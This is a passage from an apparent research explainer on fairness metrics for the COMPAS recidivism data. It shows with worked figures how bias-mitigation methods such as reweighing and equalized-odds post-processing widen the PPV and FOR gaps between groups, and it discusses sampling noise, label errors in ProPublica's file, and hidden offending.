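The same model satisfies FOR parity at the lowest cutoff and PPV parity at the highest, to the nearest percentage point. Baumann and colleagues explain that this is because the two groups have similar distributions of scores below 0.15 and above 0.85. The PPV gap at the lowest cutoff and the FOR gap at the highest are both 8 points, close to the base-rate gap of 9. At the lowest cutoff, more than 90% of each group is predicted positive, so the PPVs are close to the base rates. At the highest, fewer than 10% are predicted positive, so the FORs are close to the base rates.

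They conclude that it is misleading to call a model fair because it meets PPV or FOR parity, since that parity may hold only under one view of how serious each type of error is. They direct this criticism at Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. It also applies to studies of bias mitigation methods, because a baseline gap measured at one cutoff, usually 0.50, may be much larger or smaller at another.

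These figures combine the effect of the cutoff with any miscalibration in the model. To separate the two, Benger and Ligett replaced each COMPAS decile with the pooled arrest rate of Black and white defendants at that decile, and treated the result as calibrated in both groups. With a cutoff of one half, the PPVs were 66.1% for white defendants and 68.1% for Black defendants, and the FORs were 32.7% and 36.2%, respectively. Because each score represents the same arrest rate in both groups by construction, the gaps of 2.0 and 3.5 points come entirely from the groups' different score distributions.

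Calibration does not always keep the gaps this small. Benger and Ligett did the same analysis for FICO credit scores, where a positive prediction means that the borrower is expected not to default. They used each group's own repayment rate at every score, so these scores are also calibrated within groups. At a cutoff of one half, the PPVs were 91.0% for white borrowers and 78.5% for Black borrowers, a gap of 12.5 points. The FORs were 19.8% and 12.9%, respectively.

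### Calibration as a by-product of training

Developers often get approximate groupwise calibration without trying. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, which measures how far its scores are from the actual outcomes. Suppose people in one group with a score of 0.6 have the outcome only 50% of the time. Changing their scores to 0.5 would reduce their average squared error by 0.01. A model whose loss is close to the lowest possible therefore cannot have many such errors in any large group.

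Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this idea into a bound. They compare a model's loss with that of an ideal score, which gives the true probability of the outcome for each combination of features and group. The difference is the excess loss. They define a calibration gap, the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate among people in their group with that score. For squared error, they prove that:

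calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

The same bound holds for the sufficiency gap, which measures how far a group's outcome rate at a given score is from the overall rate at that score. Both gaps concern the score before anyone applies a cutoff, so the theorem does not imply equal PPVs or FORs. The bound is also loose because it grows with the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.0001 limits the gap to 4 percentage points, but 0.01 limits it only to 40. The bound for a single group weakens as the group gets smaller.

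Liu and colleagues name three conditions for a small excess loss: a flexible enough type of model, enough training data, and features that reveal group membership reasonably well. When group membership matters for the outcome, more data cannot make up for features that reveal too little about it. For example, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, COMPAS overstates women's risk because the score ignores gender and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories.

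For race, the evidence from trained models is more favourable. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on seven features of the 7,214 Broward County defendants and repeated the experiment with 20 random draws of training data. The sufficiency gap by race shrank as they added training examples, but the gap by gender stayed at about 0.03. In a census dataset of 48,842 people, used to predict income, the gap by race approached zero. Leaving race and gender out of that model made its scores only slightly less calibrated.

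In the Broward County experiment, more data did not eliminate the gap in equalized odds. Among people with the same outcome, the average difference between a group's mean score and the overall mean score settled at about 0.05. Liu and colleagues prove that some difference must remain when base rates differ, prediction is imperfect and the excess loss is small. A bias mitigation method that removes the difference must therefore increase the loss, which also weakens the guarantee of calibration.

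This is one reason the PPV and FOR gaps often start small. When Benger and Ligett trained an ordinary logistic regression to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000, the average gaps between men and women at a cutoff of 0.5 were 3.6 points for PPV and 3.3 points for FOR, so even a perfect mitigator could reduce either gap by only a few points. By contrast, the COMPAS labels that ProPublica examined had error-rate gaps of about 20 points, so a method aimed at error rates has much more to remove.

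## What do standard mitigation methods do to these gaps on COMPAS?

In studies that measured both gaps on the COMPAS data before and after mitigation, standard methods usually widened them. These methods mostly target selection rates or error rates, and they equalize them while often lowering accuracy by only about a point. But unequal selection rates keep the PPV and FOR gaps small on COMPAS, and these methods remove most of that inequality.

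### Reweighing

Reweighing is a pre-processing method that Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012. It gives each training record a weight that depends only on the person's group and outcome:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. In ProPublica's counts, 60.1% of the 6,150 Black and white defendants are Black, and 46.6% of the 6,150 had a new arrest. If the two were unrelated, 28.0% of the file would be Black defendants with a new arrest. The actual share is 30.9%, so each of these records gets a weight of 0.91. The four weights are:

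| | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| White | 1.18 | 0.88 |

Reweighing equalizes only the base rate, which is 46.6% for both groups in the weighted data. The method sets the weights before training and without any predictions, so PPV and FOR cannot influence them. The groups the model later classifies still have their original, unequal base rates.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe the effect on a logistic regression that includes group membership. Reweighing shifts everyone's predicted log-odds by the difference between the overall base-rate log-odds and those of their group. On ProPublica's counts, the shift is −0.19 for Black defendants and +0.30 for white defendants. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 45% for a Black defendant and 57% for a white one. Using a cutoff of 50% on the new scores is therefore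 the same as using cutoffs of 55% for Black defendants and 43% for white defendants on the old ones. (This holds in large samples, for an unpenalized model of the correct form.)

If the old scores were calibrated, PPV is the average score above the cutoff and FOR is the average score below it, so both rise and fall with the cutoff. Black defendants already had the higher PPV and FOR, so reweighing widens both gaps.

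Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighing on simulated data, repeating each experiment 3,000 times with 10,000 people. In one experiment, the base rate was 13.5% in the minority group and 10% in the majority group. Reweighing reduced the gap in false negative rates from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more cases in the minority group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. They do not report predictive values, but their average rates imply that the PPV gap grew from about 5 points to 9 and the FOR gap from about 0.3 points to 1.3.

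### Constrained and adversarial training

Exponentiated gradient reduction, a widely used in-processing method, looks for the most accurate classifier whose groups differ by no more than a set amount on a chosen metric. It works in rounds:

1. Train a classifier and measure how far it violates the constraint.
2. Raise the penalty on the violation, which changes how much each training error costs.
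3. Train again with the new costs, and repeat.

The final rule chooses at random among the classifiers from different rounds. If the constraint is equalized odds, the objective contains overall error, the TPR gap and the FPR gap, but not PPV or FOR. The original method also requires constraints that are linear in the classifier's decisions, which excludes constraints on PPV and FOR.

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, applied this method to four types of model on COMPAS, comparing Black defendants with all others. Mitigation reduced the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps from between 31 and 40 points, depending on the model, to between 3 and 7. Logistic regression lost one point of accuracy, and the neural network lost nine.

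They list predictive parity among the three most common fairness metrics but measure only equalized odds. Their results still allow an estimate of the predictive gaps. The mitigated logistic regression had an accuracy of 74%, a PPV of 73% and a TPR of 67%, which imply an FPR of about 20%. If Black and white defendants both had this TPR and FPR, and their base rates matched those in ProPublica's data, the PPV would be about 78% for Black defendants and 68% for white defendants, and the FOR would be about 30% and 21%, respectively.

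Adversarial debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two models together. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) explains that the first model predicts the outcome, and the second, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from the first model's output. Training penalizes the first model whenever the adversary succeeds. If the adversary does no better than guessing, the output carries no information about the group, which satisfies demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true outcome, the target becomes equalized odds.

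A PPV or FOR gap means that the outcome depends on the group among people with the same predicted label. Neither version of the adversary tests for this, because both predict the group from the output rather than the outcome from the group and the output.

### Post-processing for equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the standard post-processing method in 2016. It changes some of the model's decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the original decision and the person's group. The method chooses the TPR and FPR combination with the lowest expected loss among those that both groups can reach this way.

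ProPublica's counts show how this works. If both types of error are equally costly, the best combination within reach of both groups is a TPR of 61.6% and an FPR of 38.3%. To get there, the method changes the labels of two sets of people:

- 14.5% of the Black defendants with the higher-risk label, about 316 people, move to low risk.
- 19.4% of the white defendants with the low-risk label, about 311 people, move to higher risk.

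| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 72.0% | 61.6% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 38.3% | 23.5% | 38.3% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 63.0% | 59.1% | 51.0% |
| FOR | 35.0% | 39.8% | 28.8% | 28.8% |

The PPV gap grows from 3.8 points to 11.9, and the FOR gap from 6.1 to 11.0. Removing the higher-risk label from Black defendants at random does not change their PPV, because those who keep it reoffend at the same rate as before. But 63% of those who lose it reoffend, and they join a low-risk group in which 35% reoffended, so the Black FOR rises. Only 29% of the white defendants moved into the higher-risk group reoffend, which lowers the white PPV. Accuracy falls from 65% to 62%.

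When a score is available, the method can instead use a different threshold for each group, choosing at random between two thresholds where necessary. This usually reduces accuracy less than changing labels at random. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on mitigators, describes a recent implementation by Cruz and Hardt called error-parity. Error-parity minimizes risk subject to equal error rates. According to the sheet, it achieves exact equality, while many pre-processing and in-processing methods only come close.

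### Measured gaps on COMPAS

Jiang and Dobriban published one of the few comparisons that report both predictive gaps. They used 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and trained a small neural network that included race as an input. In each run, they used 30% of the data to train the network, 35% to fit the post-processing and 35% to test the result. The figures are averages over 50 random seeds, with gaps in percentage points:

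| Method | Accuracy | Selection rate gap | TPR gap | FPR gap | PPV gap | FOR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 68% | 28 | 27 | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 67% | 6 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Equalized odds | 67% | 10 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Equal TPR only | 68% | 15 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Four criteria, including PPV | 61% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |

The middle three rows come from a linear post-processing method by Xian and Zhao (2024), which sets group-specific thresholds and is related to the earlier method by Hardt and colleagues. The target for these gaps was 5 points, except in the equal TPR row, where it was 10.

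Equalizing selection rates or error rates roughly doubled the PPV gap and nearly tripled the FOR gap. Accuracy fell by only one point, so a developer who checked accuracy and the targeted metric would probably consider either method a success. Equalizing only the TPR, with the looser target, widened the predictive gaps less but left larger differences in selection rates and TPR.

The last row shows Jiang and Dobriban's own method, which limits the gaps in selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV at the same time. It kept the average PPV gap at 7 points, slightly above the target of 5, but the FOR gap, which it did not limit, grew to 15 points and accuracy dropped to 61%. A version that used the test data to find the best possible rates did little better, with a PPV gap of 5 points, a FOR gap of 16 points and accuracy of 62%.

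Two earlier methods that target several fairness criteria also left larger FOR gaps than the unmitigated model had. Hsu and colleagues' method (2022) left gaps of 8 points in PPV and 7 in FOR. Celis and colleagues' method (2019) left gaps of 6 points in PPV and 15 in FOR, and was only 50% accurate.

### Checking the table against the base rates

Under exact demographic parity, the base-rate gap is a weighted average of the PPV and FOR gaps, so it must lie between them. Jiang and Dobriban do not give each group's base rate for the recidivism label they used. But the two-year arrest rates in the same file differ by 13 points, which is between the 9- and 15-point gaps in the demographic parity row.

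A closer check must include the 6-point selection rate gap that remained. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, assumes that half of all defendants received the positive label and that every gap has the same direction. The PPV and FOR gaps then contribute (15 + 9) / 2 = 12 points. With an accuracy of 67% and half of the labels positive, PPV exceeds FOR by about 34 points, so the selection rate gap adds 6 × 0.34, or about 2 points, for a total of about 14.

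The other rows give similar totals from very different components:

| Method | From PPV and FOR gaps | From selection rate gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Demographic parity | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Equalized odds | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Four criteria, including PPV | 11 | 1 | 12 |

The totals stay near the base-rate gap of 13 points. They are unlikely to match it exactly, because the published figures are rounded averages of absolute gaps and the actual selection rates may differ from one half. The selection rate gap makes up about two-thirds of the total without mitigation, but the PPV and FOR gaps make up most of it under any of the three constraints.

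### Reweighing on COMPAS

*Fair Enough* has comparable results for reweighing. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, trained logistic regressions on seven datasets, with and without mitigation, and calculated 26 fairness metrics on each of 25 test splits. They also tested the Meta Fair Classifier, an implementation of the method by Celis and colleagues. Their COMPAS figures appear to compare men with women and to treat reoffending as the positive outcome, since the base rates they imply, about 47% and 37%, are close to those of men and women in ProPublica's data. The median gaps, men minus women, were:

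| Gap (percentage points) | No mitigation | Reweighing | Meta Fair Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 26.4 | 4.9 | 20.5 |
| TPR | 27.3 | 0.4 | 21.2 |
| FPR | 18.6 | 1.4 | 17.0 |
| PPV | 4.0 | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| FOR | 6.7 | 11.3 | 6.1 |

Reweighing nearly eliminated the error-rate gaps, although its weights adjust only the base rate in the training data. It also more than tripled the PPV gap. Majumder and colleagues follow an AIF360 convention that counts a difference of at most 10 points as fair. By this rule, the unmitigated model was fair in PPV and FOR and unfair in selection rate, TPR and FPR. Reweighing reversed all five results.

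The Meta Fair Classifier narrowed the two predictive gaps by 0.3 and 0.6 points, much less than the variation between test splits. It also left most of the selection rate and error-rate gaps in place.

### Results on other data

The same pattern appears in data on income and health. Jiang and Dobriban repeated their experiment on ACSIncome, a census dataset of more than 1.6 million people, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000. For the five racial groups, each gap is the largest difference between any two of them:

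| Method | PPV gap, sex | FOR gap, sex | PPV gap, race | FOR gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 5 | 6 | 23 | 8 |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 12 | 35 | 15 |
| Equalized odds | 10 | 9 | 33 | 14 |
| Four criteria, including PPV | 5 | 14 | 7 | 23 |

Enforcing demographic parity or equalized odds widened both gaps in each comparison and lowered accuracy by about one point. This dataset is about 300 times the size of the COMPAS sample, so a small test set cannot explain the result.

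The table also contains the largest improvement in any of these studies. Constraining PPV along with the other three criteria reduced the PPV gap by race from 23 points to 7, but the FOR gap rose from 8 points to 23, and accuracy fell from 79% to 69%.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found a smaller effect in heart disease screening. A model with a single threshold detected 75% of previous heart attacks in women and 89% in men. Reweighing and group-specific thresholds each reduced this TPR gap to about one point. Closing the TPR gap also reduced the FPR gap from 14.1 points to 0.7, but widened the PPV gap from 3.8 points to 7.0.

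*Fair Enough* reports one partial exception, on a heart disease dataset. Reweighing reduced the median PPV gap between age groups from 9.1 points to 0.9, but the FOR gap rose from 14.0 points to 21.1. The dataset has only 297 people, and the middle half of the PPV results after reweighing spanned 20 points, so this is weak evidence that reweighing reduces the PPV gap.

### Why many studies miss the change

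Majumder and colleagues also examined which fairness metrics move together. They calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 26 metrics across datasets, models and test splits, then grouped the strongly correlated metrics, which gave seven clusters. Differences in selection rate, TPR and FPR fell into one cluster, and FOR differences fell into another with differences in overall error. Differences in the false discovery rate (1 − PPV) formed a third with the false discovery rate ratio.

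They recommend testing one metric from each relevant cluster. By that standard, a study that reports only demographic parity and equalized odds measures one cluster twice and doesn't measure PPV or FOR. The clusters depend on the datasets and on where the researchers cut the tree of correlations, but the COMPAS results above show why the separation matters.

Many recent benchmarks report only metrics from the first cluster. The largest, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested eight mitigators on five datasets, including COMPAS, with four types of model. The mitigators included reweighing, adversarial debiasing and the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. Chen and colleagues ran each combination 20 times and recorded each group's selection rate, TPR and FPR. The positive label here is the favorable one, such as "no recidivism", and the privileged group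 is the one that usually receives it more often.

They found that mitigation mostly took favorable labels from one group and gave them to the other. Across 256 combinations of mitigator and task with a single protected attribute, the results were:

| | Significant decrease | Significant increase |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, privileged group | 52% | 7% |
| Selection rate, unprivileged group | 3% | 64% |
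| TPR, privileged group | 51% | 7% |
| TPR, unprivileged group | 4% | 55% |
| FPR, privileged group | 46% | 7% |
| FPR, unprivileged group | 3% | 61% |

All eight methods followed this pattern, which Chen and colleagues call a zero-sum trade-off. They contrast it with earlier studies of image and language models, where mitigation tended to reduce performance for every group.

Their averages also give a rough indication of what happened to PPV. As with COMPAS's own labels, a higher ratio of TPR to FPR in the group with the lower base rate helps keep the PPV gap small. Dividing the average TPRs by the average FPRs gives these ratios:

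| Method | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 2.11 | 2.64 |
| Reweighing | 2.22 | 2.48 |
| Post-processing for equalized odds | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 1.96 | 2.76 |

Reweighing and post-processing bring the two ratios closer together, which removes part of the offset. Adversarial debiasing moves them further apart, so these averages give no reason to expect it to widen the PPV gap. However, the averages combine very different datasets and cannot replace PPVs measured on each one.

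Other recent studies also omit PPV and FOR. *BiasGuard* (2025) compares post-processing methods on COMPAS by sex, reporting accuracy, equalized odds and disparate impact (the ratio of selection rates). Narla applied group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations, including COMPAS, and measured demographic parity and equalized odds in all of them. Narla cites the impossibility results as a reason to report several metrics, but reports neither PPV nor FOR.

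Narla's results show that a mitigator can fail to reduce even the gap it targets when that gap is small to begin with. The constraint reduced the selection rate gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5 points.

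## How much of the measured gap on COMPAS is sampling noise or label error?

In a small test set, sampling noise can produce a measured gap of several percentage points even when the true gap is zero, which limits what a study can show about the PPV and FOR gaps on COMPAS. Label errors are a separate problem because they can shift the measured gap in one direction, even in a large dataset.

### Denominators that move

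Unlike TPR and FPR, PPV and FOR have denominators that depend on the classifier's decisions. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) searches for fair thresholds by recalculating each group's PPV at every cutoff, using only the people who score at or above it. A higher cutoff leaves fewer people for estimating PPV, and a lower one leaves fewer for estimating FOR.

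A mitigator that changes labels also changes how precisely a study can measure PPV and FOR. In a test set of 1,110 Black and 737 white defendants, COMPAS's selection rates would give the higher-risk label to 653 and 256 of them, respectively. If a mitigator gave that label to only 20% of each group, the numbers would fall to 222 and 147, and the standard error of the PPV gap would be about 1.4 times as large. Mitigation would also partly change who has the label.

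### The noise floor on a COMPAS test split

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one random sample to another. For the PPV gap, it is the usual formula for a difference between two proportions:

standard error = √( PPV₁(1 − PPV₁) / n₁ + PPV₂(1 − PPV₂) / n₂ )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group with the positive label. The formula for the FOR gap uses FOR and the numbers with the negative label.

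The test set above matches a real experiment. Jiang and Dobriban tested on 35% of 5,278 defendants, or about 1,847 people, and about 60% of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data are Black. The calculations that follow are not from their paper. They use the selection rates, PPVs and FORs in ProPublica's counts as stand-ins for those of the trained network:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Standard error of the gap | Average absolute gap if the true gap is zero |
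|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label (PPV) | 653 | 256 | 3.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Negative label (FOR) | 457 | 481 | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |

The last column gives the noise floor, which is the average absolute gap that sampling error would produce if the true gap were zero. It is above zero because studies usually report the size of a gap without its sign, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel out. If the errors are approximately normal, the noise floor is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. Running more random splits makes the average gap more precise but does not bring it closer to zero.

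Without mitigation, Jiang and Dobriban's average FOR gap was 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points across 50 splits. Noise alone would give an average of 2.4 points and a standard deviation of 1.8. The reported gap is what we would expect if the true gap were about 2 points, but it is hard to distinguish from no gap. The average PPV gap was 7 points, well above the 2.9 points expected from noise alone.

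This calculation treats each test set as a fresh sample, but all 50 splits came from the same 5,278 people. For a fixed classifier, drawing the splits from the same people would reduce the spread by about a fifth and lower the FOR floor to 2.0 points. But Jiang and Dobriban retrained the network for every split, which adds variation.

A mitigator that removed the true FOR gap completely would bring the average reported gap below 3 points, but only to between 2.0 and 2.4, an improvement of at most one point. A real method would probably do worse, because it must also estimate the gap from data. Suppose it made the groups' FORs exactly equal on a separate set of 1,847 people. The gap on the test set would then include the sampling error of both sets, which makes the standard error √2 times as large. The average absolute gap would be 3.4 points, slightly more than with no mitigation.

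The increases in the previous section are too large for noise to explain. After Jiang and Dobriban enforced demographic parity, the FOR gap averaged 9 points, about three standard errors from zero, and the PPV gap averaged 15 points, about four standard errors from zero. A COMPAS test set of this size is therefore large enough to show that a method has made the FOR gap much wider, but hardly large enough to show that the gap has closed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true FOR gap of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level, a test set would need about 15,000 people, and ProPublica had only 11,757 pretrial defendants in total.

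The TPR and FPR gaps are no easier to measure precisely. Their standard errors on the same test set are 3.5 and 2.9 points. But they are much easier to detect because they are about 20 points when computed from COMPAS's labels.

The same formula applies to COMPAS's own labels for all 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's counts. The PPV gap is 3.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 8, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The FOR gap is 6.1 points, with an interval from 3 to 9. The TPR and FPR gaps are each more than ten standard errors from zero.

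### An error in ProPublica's two-year file

ProPublica collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so only defendants screened with COMPAS by about 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. Barenstein found that ProPublica applied this cutoff only to people with no new arrest. It kept people screened later if they had a new arrest within two years, which added 998 recidivists to the file.

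Removing these people lowers the overall two-year arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein's corrected counts for each group give these rates:

| Quantity | Black, corrected | White, corrected | Gap, corrected | Gap, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 42.8% | 30.2% | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| TPR | 72.1% | 51.2% | 20.9 | 19.7 |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| PPV | 54.6% | 48.6% | 6.0 | 3.8 |
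| FOR | 27.5% | 21.6% | 5.9 | 6.1 |

The FPR cannot change, because the correction removes only people with a new arrest. The TPR hardly changes, because COMPAS gave the higher-risk label to similar shares of the extra recidivists (62%) and the other recidivists (63%). PPV and FOR each fall by 7 to 11 points, because their denominators include people with and without new arrests.

Correcting ProPublica's error widens the PPV gap by more than half. The correction removes 35% of the white defendants who were labelled higher-risk and arrested again, but only 29% of the Black defendants in the same group. The 95% confidence interval for the gap included zero before the correction and runs from about 2 to 10 points after it. The error therefore made COMPAS look closer to predictive parity than it was. Barenstein notes that Northpointe and Flores and colleagues used the same files to defend COMPAS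 without finding the error.

The conflict between fairness criteria hardly changes, because the base rates fall by similar amounts in both groups. The base-rate odds are now 1.73 times as high for Black defendants, up from 1.63, so equalizing error rates would leave a slightly larger difference in the odds of PPV and FOR.

The corrected file still has other faults. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 of its matches between COMPAS scores and criminal records and found errors in 3.75% of them. That rate is about as large as the smaller gaps at issue, although mismatches widen or narrow a gap only if they affect the groups or labels differently. ProPublica also left out the last 756 people in its list, many of whom were screened early enough to qualify, and Barenstein could not determine why.

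Jiang and Dobriban started from the same two-year file, but their label counts any later arrest in the records. In the full file, this adds 220 people whose new arrest came after more than two years. Their base rates are therefore higher than even those from ProPublica's uncorrected two-year label.

### Arrests as a stand-in for offences

Even a file without errors would record arrests, not offences. Police never learn of some offences, and their decisions about where to patrol and whom to arrest can affect groups differently. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, it cites some evidence, though limited, that unequal enforcement is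 not a major factor in arrests.

Nobody knows how many COMPAS defendants reoffended without an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues therefore ask how the fairness measures would change under different assumptions about these "hidden recidivists". Their main analysis makes two simplifying assumptions, which they call implausible:

- Everyone with a new arrest did reoffend, so there are no false arrests.
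- The records for Black defendants are complete, so all the hidden recidivists are white.

The second assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the hidden recidivists can also represent the excess among white defendants relative to Black defendants. An appendix extends the analysis to hidden offending in both groups.

The analysis has one main parameter, α, which is hidden recidivists as a share of all white defendants. It has two parts: α₁ for those with the higher-risk label and α₀ for those with the low-risk label. Hidden recidivists count as successes for the higher-risk label and as misses for the low-risk label, so both predictive values can only rise:

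true PPV = recorded PPV + α₁ / μ

true FOR = recorded FOR + α₀ / (1 − μ)

Fogliato and colleagues derive the PPV formula, and the same reasoning gives the one for FOR. On COMPAS, they set α to 0.12, which makes the white reoffending rate equal to the recorded Black rate. In ProPublica's counts, that means about 294 hidden recidivists among 2,454 white defendants. The lowest and highest possible rates depend on which labels those 294 people have. Applying the formulas to the counts gives:

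| Quantity | Black, recorded | White, recorded | White, possible range | White, if hidden recidivists have the same mix of labels as recorded ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 59–94% | 77% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% | 29–47% | 38% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 5–29% | 16% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% | 37–60% | 48% |

The error rates would remain unequal in every case. The white FPR could not exceed 29%, compared with the Black rate of 45%, and the white FNR could not fall below 37%, compared with the Black rate of 28%. Fogliato and colleagues found that most ways of dividing the hidden recidivists between the two labels widen the recorded disparities. They also proved that, on these data, hidden offending cannot narrow both error-rate gaps at once, because narrowing the FPR gap would require most hidden recidivists to have the low-risk label, and narrowing the FNR gap would require most of them to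 have the higher-risk label.

Even if the groups actually reoffended at equal rates, COMPAS would still have unequal error rates because of its labels. This result weakens a common reading of the impossibility theorems, that its error rates differ only because the groups reoffend at different rates.

COMPAS's predictive values would also be unequal. The PPVs would match if 33 of the 294 hidden white recidivists were labeled higher-risk, but the other 261 would then be labeled low-risk, raising the white FOR to 45%, ten points above the Black rate. The two gaps cannot both close because, by the base-rate identity, groups with equal base rates, PPVs and FORs must have equal selection rates, and COMPAS labels 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher-risk.

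Much less hidden offending would undermine the claim that COMPAS is calibrated by race. Fogliato and colleagues compared arrest rates at each score using a chi-squared test and found no significant racial difference in the recorded data. Adding 20 hidden recidivists, all with a score of 8, would make the difference significant. If at most a tenth of the true recidivists at any score could be hidden, 30 would be enough. A regression test like the one Flores and colleagues used could fail at an α of 0.04, depending on who the hidden recidivists are, and might fail in every case at 0.07.

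These are worst cases. The smallest numbers hold only if all the hidden recidivists have particular scores, and Fogliato and colleagues' simulations suggest that they would probably be spread across the range of scores. The analysis shows how much hidden offending would overturn a finding, but does not estimate how much there is.

### Mitigation when some offences are hidden

Hidden offending could also change conclusions about how well mitigation methods work. Fogliato and colleagues compared four classifiers on COMPAS, each labelling about 30% of defendants as high risk. An ordinary logistic regression and COMPAS's own score with a higher cutoff had no mitigation. The other two classifiers aimed for equal true positive rates, one through constrained training and one through the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues.

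No pattern of hidden offending with α up to 0.2 could equalize the error rates of the classifiers without mitigation. Equal error rates became possible for the two classifiers with mitigation once α exceeded 0.08. At an α of 0.12, the classifier with constrained training came close to parity in PPV, FPR and FNR simultaneously if a third of the hidden recidivists were labeled high-risk.

A mitigator that widens the PPV gap measured on recorded reoffending could therefore be narrowing the gap measured on actual reoffending. Fairness criteria conflict because base rates are unequal, so if unequal policing created part of the recorded difference in base rates, it also created part of the conflict. But it could account for the whole conflict on COMPAS only if about one in eight white defendants reoffended without an arrest, plus enough more to match any hidden reoffending among Black defendants.

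### COMPAS as a benchmark

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a generic test of fairness methods. Their team included specialists in criminal justice as well as computer scientists. They describe problems in every part of the data:

- **Outcomes:** The two-year period includes arrests after a defendant's case had closed, although a pretrial tool should predict behaviour before then. People with and without new arrests also had different follow-up periods.
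- **Groups:** The race categories treat Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity. In other criminal justice data, officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they designated as Black.
- **Features:** Prior arrests reflect past policing as well as past behaviour.
- **Selection:** Researchers can observe a new arrest only if the defendant was free to commit an offence, and judges may detain groups at different rates.

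Bao and colleagues add that a fairer score may not lead to fairer decisions, because judges can ignore it or follow it selectively. They attribute COMPAS's popularity partly to publishing habits. An influential paper uses the dataset, other researchers repeat the experiment for comparison, and reviewers come to expect it. They recommend well-designed simulations for researchers who only need to demonstrate a method, and collaboration with criminal justice researchers for those who want to draw conclusions about courts.

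Others have accepted much of this criticism without abandoning the data. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credits COMPAS with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness and capturing relevant aspects of the tool and the local justice system, but describes several limitations to its continued use as a general benchmark. For example, the data do not clearly indicate whether a defendant was in jail or free before trial. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with an earlier method and cautions that the dataset has no reliable ground truth.

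The criticism is strongest against studies that rank mitigators by small differences on COMPAS, or that present a smaller gap as progress towards fairer courts. It has less force against using the data to illustrate how the gaps constrain each other. That relationship is arithmetic, and it holds for any set of labels:

| Labels | Base-rate gap | Selection rate gap | PPV gap | FOR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
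| ProPublica's file | 12.1 | 24.0 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Barenstein's correction | 12.6 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Equal reoffending (α = 0.12) | 0.1 | 24.0 | −14.2 | −2.6 |

The last row assumes that hidden recidivists have the same mix of labels as recorded ones. Negative gaps mean a higher rate for white defendants. The base-rate identity holds exactly in all three rows but sets very different limits. If a mitigator equalized selection rates, the weighted average of the PPV and FOR gaps would have to be about 12 points on ProPublica's labels and 13 on the corrected ones. If the groups actually reoffended at the same rate, both gaps could be zero.

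## Can one of the two gaps be closed on its own?

A method can usually close either gap on its own if it targets that gap and is allowed to set a different cutoff for each group. With a calibrated score, raising a group's cutoff raises its PPV from the base rate, when everyone is predicted positive, to the top score, when almost nobody is. Two groups can therefore share any PPV between the higher of their base rates and the lower of their top scores. Raising the cutoff also raises a group's FOR, from its lowest score to its base rate, so the groups can share any FOR between the higher of their lowest scores and the lower of their base rates.

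The most accurate classifier that equalizes positive predictive value or false omission rate is harder to find, and it sometimes treats people in ways that few would accept.

### Why a ratio is harder to constrain

Suppose two classifiers each have equal TPRs across groups. If a coin toss decides which of them labels each person, the TPRs stay equal, because each group's TPR is the average of the two. PPV does not average this way, because the classifier that selects more people counts for more:

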